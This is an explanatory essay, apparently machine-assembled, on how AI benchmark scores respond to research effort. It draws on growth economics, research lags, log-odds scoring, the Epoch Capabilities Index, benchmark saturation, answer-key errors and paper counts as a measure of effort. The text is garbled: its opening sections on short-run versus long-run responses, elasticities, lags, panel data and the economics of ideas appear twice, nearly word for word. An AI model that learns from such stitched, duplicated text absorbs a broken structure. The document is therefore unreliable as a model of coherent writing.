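# How Quickly AI Benchmark Performance Responds to Research Effort

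## What it means for AI progress to respond to research effort

AI systems improve partly because people do research on them, and a small literature in economics and forecasting estimates how much extra improvement comes from extra research. Progress in that literature usually means higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached by a given date. Research effort covers the researchers at work in a period, the computing power they use for experiments and, lately, the AI systems that do part of the research. The scores reflect the field's accumulated know-how, or technology level, which nobody observes directly.

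The table gives invented scores for three ways progress on a benchmark could unfold after more researchers join. At first, 100 researchers work on the benchmark. The state of the art is 50 points out of 100 and has been rising by 2 points a year. Another 100 researchers then join, and all 200 stay.

| Years after the doubling | Old trend | Immediate lasting gain | Gain that builds over years | Early gain, partly reversed |
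|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 58 | 53 | 62 |
| 2 | 54 | 60 | 57 | 63 |
| 3 | 56 | 62 | 61 | 64 |
| 4 | 58 | 64 | 64 | 65 |
| 5 | 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

After five years, the benchmark is 6 points above its old trend on every path, so comparing only the start and the end would show the same effect each time. After one year, the measured effect would be 6 points, 1 point or 10 points, depending on the path. Economists call the change in the same period as the rise in effort the short-run response, and the change once adjustment is complete the long-run response. The two are equal only when the gain is immediate and lasting.

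The partly reversed gain is the easiest to misread because the state of the art is a running maximum, so the score never falls. Only the lead over the old trend shrinks, from 10 points to 6. On a chart, this looks like a few years in which the score climbs 1 point a year instead of 2. This can happen when the newcomers immediately find easy improvements, some of which the original 100 researchers would have found a little later anyway.

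### Level and growth rate

On all three paths, the doubling permanently raises the level of performance but only temporarily raises the growth rate. If the gain is immediate, the score rises 8 points in the first year and 2 points a year after that. In principle, the doubling could instead raise the growth rate from 2 points a year to 4 for as long as the 200 researchers stay. After ten years, the score would be 70 on the old trend, 76 with a lasting 6-point gain, and 90 with the doubled growth rate.

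Economists have debated this distinction for whole economies since the early 1990s, when several prominent models implied that more research would make growth permanently faster. Jones (1995) called that prediction plainly inconsistent with the historical record. In the United States, for example, the share of workers engaged in research and development (R&D) tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three-quarters of one percent, but growth did not rise in proportion, according to Jones (2002). The alternative is a "level effect", in which growth speeds up for some years and then returns to its old rate, while income stays permanently higher. Jones (1995) estimated that a permanent increase in investment in general, as opposed to research, affects growth for only eight to ten years.

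Most work on AI now borrows a version of the theory in which long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the simplest case, in which the stock of ideas on a steady path is directly proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers once eventually doubles the stock of ideas compared with what it would have been, but does not permanently raise its growth rate. Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing at a faster rate. A laboratory that doubles its staff and then stops hiring should therefore expect only a temporary speedup in progress.

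### Terms for measuring a response

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more researchers raise the technology level by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Percentages compound over large changes, so at a constant elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the technology level by the square root of two, a gain of about 41% rather than 50%. An elasticity also needs a stated time horizon, because the three paths in the table would yield very different elasticities after one year but the same one after five.

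A stock is a quantity measured at a moment, and a flow is the amount added to or removed from it over a period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats algorithmic efficiency as a stock, defined as the inverse of the training compute (the computing power spent on training a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. The flow is the improvement that research adds. One simple measure in the paper is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Research effort is also a flow, so this year's effort should be compared with this year's improvement rather than with the level of efficiency, which reflects the whole history of effort.

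A lag is the time between a cause and its effect. A team that begins work on a new training method in January and sees it in a released model in October has a lag of nine months. Lags in other fields can be far longer. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) describes the two standard models for American agriculture, which spread the effect of one year's research over 35 and 50 years. The research has no effect at first. Its effect then rises as breeders finish new varieties and farmers adopt them, and declines as pests adapt and better varieties take over. Most studies of industrial research instead assume that the full effect comes at once and decays from then on. Of 1,464 published estimates of the return to industrial research that the paper cites, 88% assume no initial delay, and 64% assume that knowledge depreciates at 15% a year.

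These shapes describe the effect of a single year's research, while the paths in the table describe the effect of a lasting rise in research. If knowledge does wear out at 15% a year and research spending doubles permanently, the stock of knowledge will eventually double too. But it closes only 15% of the remaining gap each year, so getting halfway takes a little over four years. The gain therefore builds over years, even though the effect of each year's research is immediate and then fades. Wearing-out alone also cannot produce a partial reversal, because each additional year of extra research still adds to the total. The lead over trend can shrink while effort stays high only if extra work today reduces what later work finds, for instance by using up the easy ideas. Economists have regressions designed to separate such cases, such as error-correction models.

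Data provide limited evidence about the shape of a research lag, even in agriculture, where records go back a century. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) prefer a 50-year lag for American farming. They reject the shapes usually used in studies of industry and economic growth, partly because of statistical tests and partly because of prior knowledge of how farming works. They estimate the elasticity of farm productivity with respect to the stock of knowledge at 0.21, so doubling the stock would raise productivity by about 16%. But they report that several quite different lag shapes give similar elasticities on these data, and they follow the economist Zvi Griliches's advice to choose the shape from knowledge of the industry rather than expect the data to determine it. The size of a long-run response may therefore be much easier to estimate than its timing.

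A time trend is the part of a change that occurs as time passes, regardless of effort. In the example, it is the 2 points a year. Trends can also curve. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. It attributes this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The choice of curve matters because a trend that bends upward leaves less of the rise to attribute to effort.

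Panel data are observations of several units over several periods. For example, yearly scores and author counts for three benchmarks, in image recognition, translation and question answering, from 2015 to 2020 make a panel of 18 observations. If translation were both hard and popular, it would have low scores and many authors throughout, and a naive comparison across the three benchmarks would suggest that researchers make scores worse. A fixed effect avoids this by giving each benchmark its own constant, so that the regression compares translation in years with many authors to translation in years with few. A constant for each year does the same for anything that raises all scores together, such as a new generation of chips, but it also removes the effect of any increase in research effort shared by all the benchmarks.

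Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use constants of this kind. They study the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a software task, timed by how long it takes a human, an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. They took two families of models in several sizes and gave each pairing of family and benchmark its own constant. A single slope on training compute then accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation.

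### The economics of ideas

The question comes from growth economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They counted "effective" researchers, meaning research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That growth rate, about 35% a year, held steady for decades, but sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by the same factor.

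They found the same pattern across much of the economy, though not everywhere. Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that research on corn and soybean yields grew at least 6-fold, and more than 20-fold on a narrow definition, without a matching rise in yield growth. For cotton and wheat, constant effort sustained constant growth over long stretches. Clancy also considers the objection that yield is the wrong measure, since breeders work on pest resistance and much else. For corn research to have stayed equally productive, the share of it aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95%, which Clancy finds hard to believe.

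Another objection is that measuring growth in percentages can make research seem to be getting harder when it isn't. Clancy imagines cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when they have ten and by 1% when they have a hundred, though inventing a recipe has not become any harder. Bloom and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that it might have been more accurate to ask in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This hardly weakens the finding for a forecaster. If people have come to expect a steady percentage gain each year, achieving it still takes ever more researchers.

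Alston and Pardey's deeper criticism concerns timing. Dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers assumes that research takes effect immediately and lasts forever, and in agriculture it does neither. If knowledge loses value over time, a constant amount of research eventually only replaces what is lost, and growth stops even though each researcher is as productive as ever. In wheat, where they could count new varieties directly, output rose from about 4 a year around 1920 to about 70 by the mid-2010s, while the number of breeders stayed roughly flat after 1970. They do not dispute that effort has risen far more than growth, but they reject the inference that researchers have become worse at finding ideas. I think the criticism is strong for farming, where a plant-breeding programme takes years, and weaker for machine learning, where many experiments finish in hours or days.

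## What it means for AI progress to respond to research effort

AI systems improve partly because people do research on them. In a small literature, economists and forecasters try to measure how much extra improvement comes from extra research. They usually measure progress by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached by a given date. Research effort includes the researchers at work in a period, the computing power they use for experiments and, lately, the AI systems that do part of the research. The scores reflect the field's accumulated know-how, or technology level, which nobody observes directly.

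Suppose 100 researchers are working on one benchmark. The best score is 50 out of 100 and has been rising by 2 points a year. Another 100 researchers then join, and all 200 stay. The table gives invented scores for three ways progress could then unfold.

| Years after the doubling | Old trend | Immediate lasting gain | Gain that builds over years | Early gain, partly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
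| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 58 | 53 | 62 |
| 2 | 54 | 60 | 57 | 63 |
| 3 | 56 | 62 | 61 | 64 |
| 4 | 58 | 64 | 64 | 65 |
| 5 | 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

After five years, the benchmark is 6 points above its old trend on every path, so comparing only the start and the end would show the same effect. After one year, the measured effect would be 6, 1 or 10 points, depending on the path. In economics, the short-run response is the change in the same period as the rise in effort, and the long-run response is the change once adjustment is complete.

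The partly reversed gain is the easiest to misread. The state of the art is a running maximum, so the score never falls, even as the lead over the old trend shrinks from 10 points to 6. On a chart, this looks like a few years in which the score climbs 1 point a year instead of 2. This can happen if the newcomers immediately find easy improvements, some of which the original 100 researchers would have found a little later anyway.

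### Level and growth rate

On all three paths, the doubling permanently raises the level of performance but only temporarily raises the growth rate. If the gain is immediate, the score rises 8 points in the first year and 2 points a year after that. The doubling could in principle raise the growth rate instead, from 2 points a year to 4, for as long as the 200 researchers stay. After ten years, the score would be 70 points on the old trend, 76 with a lasting 6-point gain, and 90 with a doubled growth rate.

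Economists have debated this distinction for whole economies since the early 1990s, when several prominent models implied that more research would permanently speed up growth. Jones (1995) called that prediction obviously inconsistent with the historical record. According to Jones (2002), the share of US workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%, yet productivity growth held steady or declined. The alternative is a "level effect", in which growth speeds up for some years and then returns to its old rate, leaving income permanently higher than it would have been. Jones (1995) estimated that a permanent increase in investment in general, rather than in research specifically, affects growth for only eight to ten years.

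Much work on AI now borrows a version of the theory in which long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives a simple case in which the stock of ideas on a steady growth path is directly proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers once eventually doubles the stock of ideas relative to where it would have been, but has no further effect. Growth stays higher only if effort keeps growing faster. A laboratory that doubles its staff and then stops hiring should therefore expect progress to speed up only temporarily.

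### Terms for measuring a response

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more researchers raise the technology level by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. For large changes the percentages compound, so at a constant elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the technology level by the square root of two, a gain of about 41% rather than 50%. An elasticity also needs a stated time horizon, because the three paths in the table would yield very different elasticities after one year but the same one after five.

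A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, and a flow is what adds to it or drains it over a period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats algorithmic efficiency as a stock, defined as the inverse of the training compute (the computing power used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. The flow is the improvement that research adds. The paper uses a simple gauge of efficiency, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort is also a flow, and the level of a technology reflects the whole history of that effort.

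A lag is the time between a cause and its effect. A team that begins work on a new training method in January and sees it in a released model in October has a lag of nine months. Lags in other fields can be far longer. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, describe the two main models for American agriculture, which spread the effect of one year's research over 35 and 50 years. The research has no effect at first. Its effect then rises as breeders finish new varieties and farmers adopt them, and declines as pests adapt and better varieties take over. Studies of industrial research mostly assume that the full effect is immediate and decays from then on. Of 1,464 published estimates of the return to industrial research that Alston and Pardey cite, 88% assume no initial delay, and 64% assume that knowledge wears out at exactly 15% a year.

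These shapes describe the effect of a single year's research, whereas the paths in the table describe the effect of a lasting rise in research. Suppose knowledge wears out at 15% a year and research spending doubles permanently. The stock of knowledge will eventually double too, but it closes only 15% of the remaining gap each year, so it takes a little over four years to get halfway. Each year's research has an immediate effect that then fades, but the total gain builds over years. Wearing-out alone can't cause a partial reversal, because every additional year of extra research still adds to the total. The lead over trend can shrink while effort stays high only if extra work today reduces what later work finds, for instance by using up the easy ideas. Economists can separate these cases with regressions such as error-correction models.

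The shape of the lag between research and its effects is hard to estimate from data, even in agriculture, where the records go back a century. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, prefer a 50-year lag for American farming and reject the shapes usual in studies of industry and of economic growth, partly on statistical tests and partly on prior grounds. They put the elasticity of farm productivity to the stock of knowledge at 0.21, so doubling the stock would raise productivity by about 16%. Alston and Pardey report that several quite different lag shapes give similar elasticities on such data. The size of a long-run response may therefore be much easier to estimate than its timing. To choose a lag shape, Alston and Pardey follow the economist Zvi Griliches's advice to rely on what is already known about the industry instead of trying to estimate the shape from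 the data.

A time trend is the part of a change that happens over time regardless of effort, such as the 2 points a year in the example. It need not be a straight line. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The choice of curve matters when studying effort because a trend that bends upward leaves less of the rise for effort to explain.

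Panel data are observations on several units over several periods. For example, yearly scores and author counts for three benchmarks, in image recognition, translation and question answering, from 2015 to 2020 make a panel of 18 observations. Translation might be both hard and popular, with low scores and many authors every year, and comparing the three benchmarks would then suggest that more authors lead to lower scores. A fixed effect avoids this problem by giving each benchmark its own constant, so that the regression compares translation in years with many authors to translation in years with few. A constant for each year does the same for anything that raises scores on all benchmarks together, such as a new generation of chips. But it also absorbs the effect of any increase in research effort that all the benchmarks shared.

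Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use constants of this kind in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a software task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. They took two families of models in several sizes and gave each pairing of model and benchmark its own constant. A single slope on training compute then accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation.

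### The economics of ideas

The question comes from growth economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. They counted "effective" researchers, meaning research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Chip density grew steadily at about 35% a year for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

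They found the same pattern across much of the economy, though not everywhere. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy recounts that research on corn and soybean yields grew about 6-fold on a broad definition, and more than 20-fold on a narrow one, without any matching rise in yield growth. For cotton and wheat, constant effort sustained constant growth for long stretches. Breeders also work on goals other than yield, such as pest resistance, so some object to using yield as the measure. But for corn research to have been equally productive all along, the share of it aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95%, which Clancy finds hard to believe.

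Another objection is that the finding depends on measuring progress as percentage growth rather than in absolute amounts. Clancy imagines cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when they have ten and by 1% when they have a hundred, though inventing has not become any harder. Bloom and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This hardly weakens the finding for a forecaster, because if people have come to expect a steady percentage gain each year, that gain still takes ever more researchers.

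Alston and Pardey make a deeper criticism, about timing. Dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers treats the effects of research as immediate and permanent, and in agriculture they are neither. If knowledge loses value over time, a constant amount of research eventually only replaces what is lost, and growth stops even though each researcher is as productive as ever. In wheat, where they could count new varieties directly, output rose from about 4 a year in the 1920s to about 70 by the mid-2010s, while the number of breeders stayed roughly flat after 1970. They do not dispute that effort has risen far more than growth, but they reject the inference that researchers have become worse at finding ideas. The criticism is strong for farming, where breeding a new variety takes years, but it applies less well to machine learning, where many experiments finish in hours or days.

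*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) proposed comparing measures of research effort, such as funding, with past rates of AI progress. It also noted that faster hardware both improves AI systems directly and lets researchers run more experiments. In a 2020 master's thesis, which Clancy summarises, Tamay Besiroglu made a comparison of this sort, measuring effort by the number of distinct authors publishing in a field. In computer vision, effort rose about tenfold, but progress on benchmarks did not speed up. The extra authors may still have contributed, since progress might have slowed without them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* later applied the economists' growth equation to several kinds of software. Epoch AI was interested in a future where AI systems do the research themselves, and where the returns to research would help determine whether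 progress accelerates or fades.

### Why timing matters to forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028, to estimate when AI agents would complete month-long software tasks half the time. Their estimate was 2029 if the old trend in computing power continued and 2033 with the slowdown. Their model assumes that progress adjusts almost at once. They argue that computing power has been growing so fast that half of any adjustment takes only months, but they acknowledge that they leave out the delay between obtaining the chips and having a finished model. If that delay were a year and a half, scores would follow the old trend well into 2029, and a forecaster watching them might wrongly conclude that the slowdown did not matter. Similarly, someone judging a hiring surge after six months could wrongly conclude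 that it had not helped.

Detecting a change also takes time. In simulations on synthetic data, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could reliably detect a twofold speed-up in capabilities within two to three months. That period begins when capabilities start to speed up, so any lag between research and capabilities adds to it.

A dispute from November 2026 concerns whether a recent acceleration in AI progress came from faster research or from a backlog of earlier research. OpenAI had published figures on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining and before any later training. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about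 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using spare computing power. gw admits that the evidence is partly guesswork, though it includes a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model from around March 2026 brought two years of research to fruition. If gw is right, the decline should slow in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas it should stay steep if research itself has become faster.

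## Measuring benchmark progress and research effort

The dispute over OpenAI's figures rests on one measure of output, log-perplexity, and on almost no public data about effort. Most studies of how AI progress responds to research start from benchmark scores instead, and then look for a way to measure effort. A poor measure of output or effort can change the estimated response by a factor of two or more.

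### Why percentage scores mislead

Percentage scores are limited to the range 0 to 100, so the same gain in points can be a small improvement or a large one. Going from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty of a system's errors, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. A regression on raw scores treats these gains as equal. It also makes research look ineffective on an old benchmark, because few points remain to be gained.

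The usual remedy is to work with odds. Let P be the share of questions a system answers correctly, and assume that it depends on the technology level A as follows:

P = A / (1 + A)

When A is 1, the system answers half the questions correctly. When A is 4, it answers 80%. A can grow without limit while P only approaches 100%. Rearranging gives A = P / (1 − P), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If the score moves from P₁ to P₂, the growth in A, in natural logarithms, is:

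ln(A₂ / A₁) = ln(P₂ / P₁) + ln((1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂))

The gain in log-odds is the sum of the log of the proportional rise in accuracy and the log of the proportional fall in error.

| Change in score | From higher accuracy | From fewer errors | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

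Going from 80% to 90% raises A from 4 to 9, a log-odds gain of log(9/4), or about 0.81. Going from 98% to 99% raises A from 49 to 99, a gain of about 0.70. The first gain is ten times as large in percentage points but only slightly larger in log-odds, because both halve the error rate.

The measure has a basis in test theory. In the Rasch model, a standard model of exams, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who treats an AI system's average score as a full summary of its ability is implicitly assuming the Rasch model. Under that model, a gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question, easy or hard.

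However, a benchmark score is an average over questions, and averaging weakens this property. Suppose half the questions on a test are 3 units easier than a system's ability and half are 3 units harder. The system gets 95% of the easy half, 5% of the hard half and 50% overall. If its ability rises by 1 unit, it gets 98% and 12%, or 55% overall. The log-odds have risen by 1 on each question but by only 0.2 for the overall score. The same research can therefore produce very different log-odds gains on two benchmarks, depending on how widely their questions vary in difficulty.

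Scores also need some cleaning first. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a raw score of 62.5% is only halfway from guessing to perfection. Epoch AI rescales such scores so that guessing counts as zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts have to replace those scores with slightly less extreme ones. A rise from 99% to 100% counts as 2.3 in log-odds if scores are capped at 99.9%, but 4.6 if they are capped at 99.99%. Because the result depends on the chosen cap, there is good reason to give little weight to scores at the extremes.

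### One scale for many benchmarks

Few benchmarks stay useful for long, and few models are evaluated on all of them, so measuring progress over a long period requires linking different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links them using models that were evaluated on more than one.

In an invented example, model X scores 80% on an old test and model Y scores 40% on a new one. They have no test in common, but model Z took both, scoring 50% on the old test and 10% on the new one. Z's scores imply that the new test is 2.2 log-odds units harder than the old one. X's ability is 1.4 units above the old test's difficulty. Y's ability is 0.4 units below the new test's difficulty, which puts it 1.8 units above the old test's. Y is therefore more capable than X, even though its raw score is half as high.

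The full model does this for every pair of model and benchmark at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation, which in log-odds is:

log-odds of the expected score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Each AI model has a single capability score, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope accounts for the averaging problem, because a benchmark with widely varied questions has a shallow slope. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. The two are equally difficult, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Dividing a log-odds gain by the slope converts it into ECI points. Going from 80% to 90%, a gain of 0.81 in log-odds,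 therefore takes about 4 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or computing power. This matters for studies of research effort because any trend in the index comes from the scores, not from an assumption that newer or larger models are better. The current version also gives each model a range of plausible values, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

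The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. It could have chosen 30 and 50 instead, so a rise from 130 to 143 can't usefully be called 10% growth. Differences between scores are meaningful, however. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and notes that when the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI thus behaves like the logarithm of a technology level in unknown units. A researcher can test whether it rose twice as fast in one period as in another, but estimating an elasticity of the technology level also requires tying ECI points to something with natural units.

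A single number also hides specialisation. Epoch AI found that Claude models scored better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests vision. If a laboratory moved researchers from vision to coding, the index might barely change even if performance in both fields responded strongly. Epoch AI also refits its statistical model when new results arrive, which slightly shifts the scores of old AI models, so two studies of the same years can use different past scores.

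### Efficiency as a measure of output

Algorithmic efficiency has natural units because it is defined by an amount of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use the GPT-2 gauge to track it at one fixed level of performance, which is now very low.

To measure efficiency at the frontier, Epoch AI assumed that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is the gain in capability per unit of log compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. It first estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Models in a family share the same b, so the slope of capability against log compute is k. Epoch AI then used that k to calculate b for frontier models released at different dates. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

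Because k is in an exponent, small errors in k cause large errors in the result. The three families with enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, gave k values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. If b rises by 0.3 in a year, a k of 0.20 implies that the compute requirement fell by a factor of 4.5, while a k of 0.12 implies a factor of 12. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The method also assumes that new algorithms help equally at every scale, which Epoch AI did not have the data to test.

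Efficiency is harder to calculate for recent models because developers often keep training compute secret. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database lack a training compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Benchmark scores are public for nearly all of those leading models. The ECI is therefore easier to compute for the years that interest forecasters most, although efficiency is easier to connect to a growth equation.

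### How records and ceilings distort timing

A state-of-the-art series never falls, so it does not show real declines. Suppose the best new system each year scores 60, 70, 66, 68 and 71. The record is then 60, 70, 70, 70 and 71. The drop in the third year and the recovery over the next two appear as two years without progress and then a gain of 1 point. A regression on the record would show a strong immediate response to whatever happened in the second year, followed by a lull, but would not show the decline.

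The top score sometimes stays flat for long periods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described GPT-4's time at the top of the ECI as a record run. While one model leads, its rivals may be improving quickly, but the top score doesn't rise until a new model passes the leader.

Benchmark records also depend partly on luck, and more researchers make more attempts. If many equally good systems enter a benchmark and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of 10 entries will score on average 1.5 points above their true level, and the best of 100 will score 2.5 points above it. Ten times as many entries therefore raise the record by a point without any improvement in the technology. A lucky score makes the record jump, and real progress doesn't show until it exceeds that score. The record then climbs slowly for a while, as it would after a true gain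 that partly reversed. Averaging the top few systems, or using every system's score, reduces this problem.

The ceiling on scores creates a different distortion. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest attainable score. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private gave little protection against saturation, but larger tests were less prone to it.

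The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate random error. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models' scores with the expected random error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate that error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as having 100. If the first model scores 90% on it and the fifth scores 88%, the gap is well within chance and the index is about 0.8, which they class as high saturation. With the full 10,000 questions, the gap is more than four times the expected error and the index is practically zero. When they repeated the analysis with full test sizes, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that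 half of all benchmarks are saturated.

They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores but are still far below the ceiling. The difference matters for a study of research effort because saturation may hide continued progress, while stagnation may mean that research has stopped producing gains, at least until a new approach arrives. The index cannot fully separate the two because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling.

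A benchmark becomes less precise even before scores reach its ceiling. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a score to a sensor reading whose error, in units of capability, depends on where the model sits on the curve of score against capability. On a 200-question test with ARC-AGI's slope, the random error at a score of 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, or 0.7 ECI points. At 98%, the error is only 1 percentage point, but that equals 2.4 ECI points. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use the same idea in a model where a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the current frontier. A fixed benchmark therefore loses information as AI improves, and replacing its hardest questions takes scarce and expensive experts. In their model, leaked questions also make scores less informative. If test questions enter the training data, scores can rise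 without any research.

Models can reach a benchmark's ceiling quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to last for years were saturating within months. A yearly panel may then contain only one or two informative observations per benchmark, too few to distinguish an immediate response to research effort from a delayed one.

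Faulty questions lower a benchmark's ceiling below 100%. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%. Suppose a system starts at 90% and its log-odds, measured against that ceiling, rise by a steady 0.8 a year. Its next three annual scores are 92.7%, 93.9% and 94.5%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would calculate log-odds gains of 0.34, 0.20 and 0.11, and conclude that progress was slowing quickly. Research with a steady effect would appear to have a large early effect and little lasting one. Rescaling scores by the true ceiling corrects the error, but someone has to check the questions to find that ceiling.

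Stanford HAI gives error rates from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those figures come from Truong and colleagues and cover only the questions their method flagged as suspicious, not whole benchmarks. The method ranks questions by how unusual the pattern of models' answers is, for instance when strong models fail a question that weak ones pass. Experts then confirmed faults in 42% of the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions. Earlier reviewers had found about 5% of questions invalid across the whole benchmark. Even an error rate of 5% can change how strong models rank. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before the corrections and second after them.

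Some benchmarks have very high error rates. Epoch AI reports an error rate of 43% for questions in the first version of FrontierMath, its collection of hard mathematics problems. At that rate, a perfect solver would score 57% if its answers never matched a wrong key.

Noise also produces false alarms. In Epoch AI's simulations, the method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of the runs that had none. Epoch AI therefore recommends using the method as a prompt for further investigation. An apparent break in the trend just after a hiring surge should also prompt further investigation.

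### Counting papers and authors

Measures of research effort have received less attention than measures of output, and they may be worse. For university research, papers are the easiest thing to count. They cover many fields and decades and cost little to collect. Clancy notes that Bloom and colleagues fell back on publications and clinical trials to measure effort in medicine, because it is hard to tell which researchers work on which disease.

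The main problem with measuring research effort by counting papers is that research in one field can contribute to progress in another. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to AI research using the number of natural language processing papers as the input for language models, a measure they themselves criticised. Language models rely on residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers of a network, and that idea drew heavily on computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the vision researchers, but adding all vision papers would be no better, since most of them have nothing to do with language.

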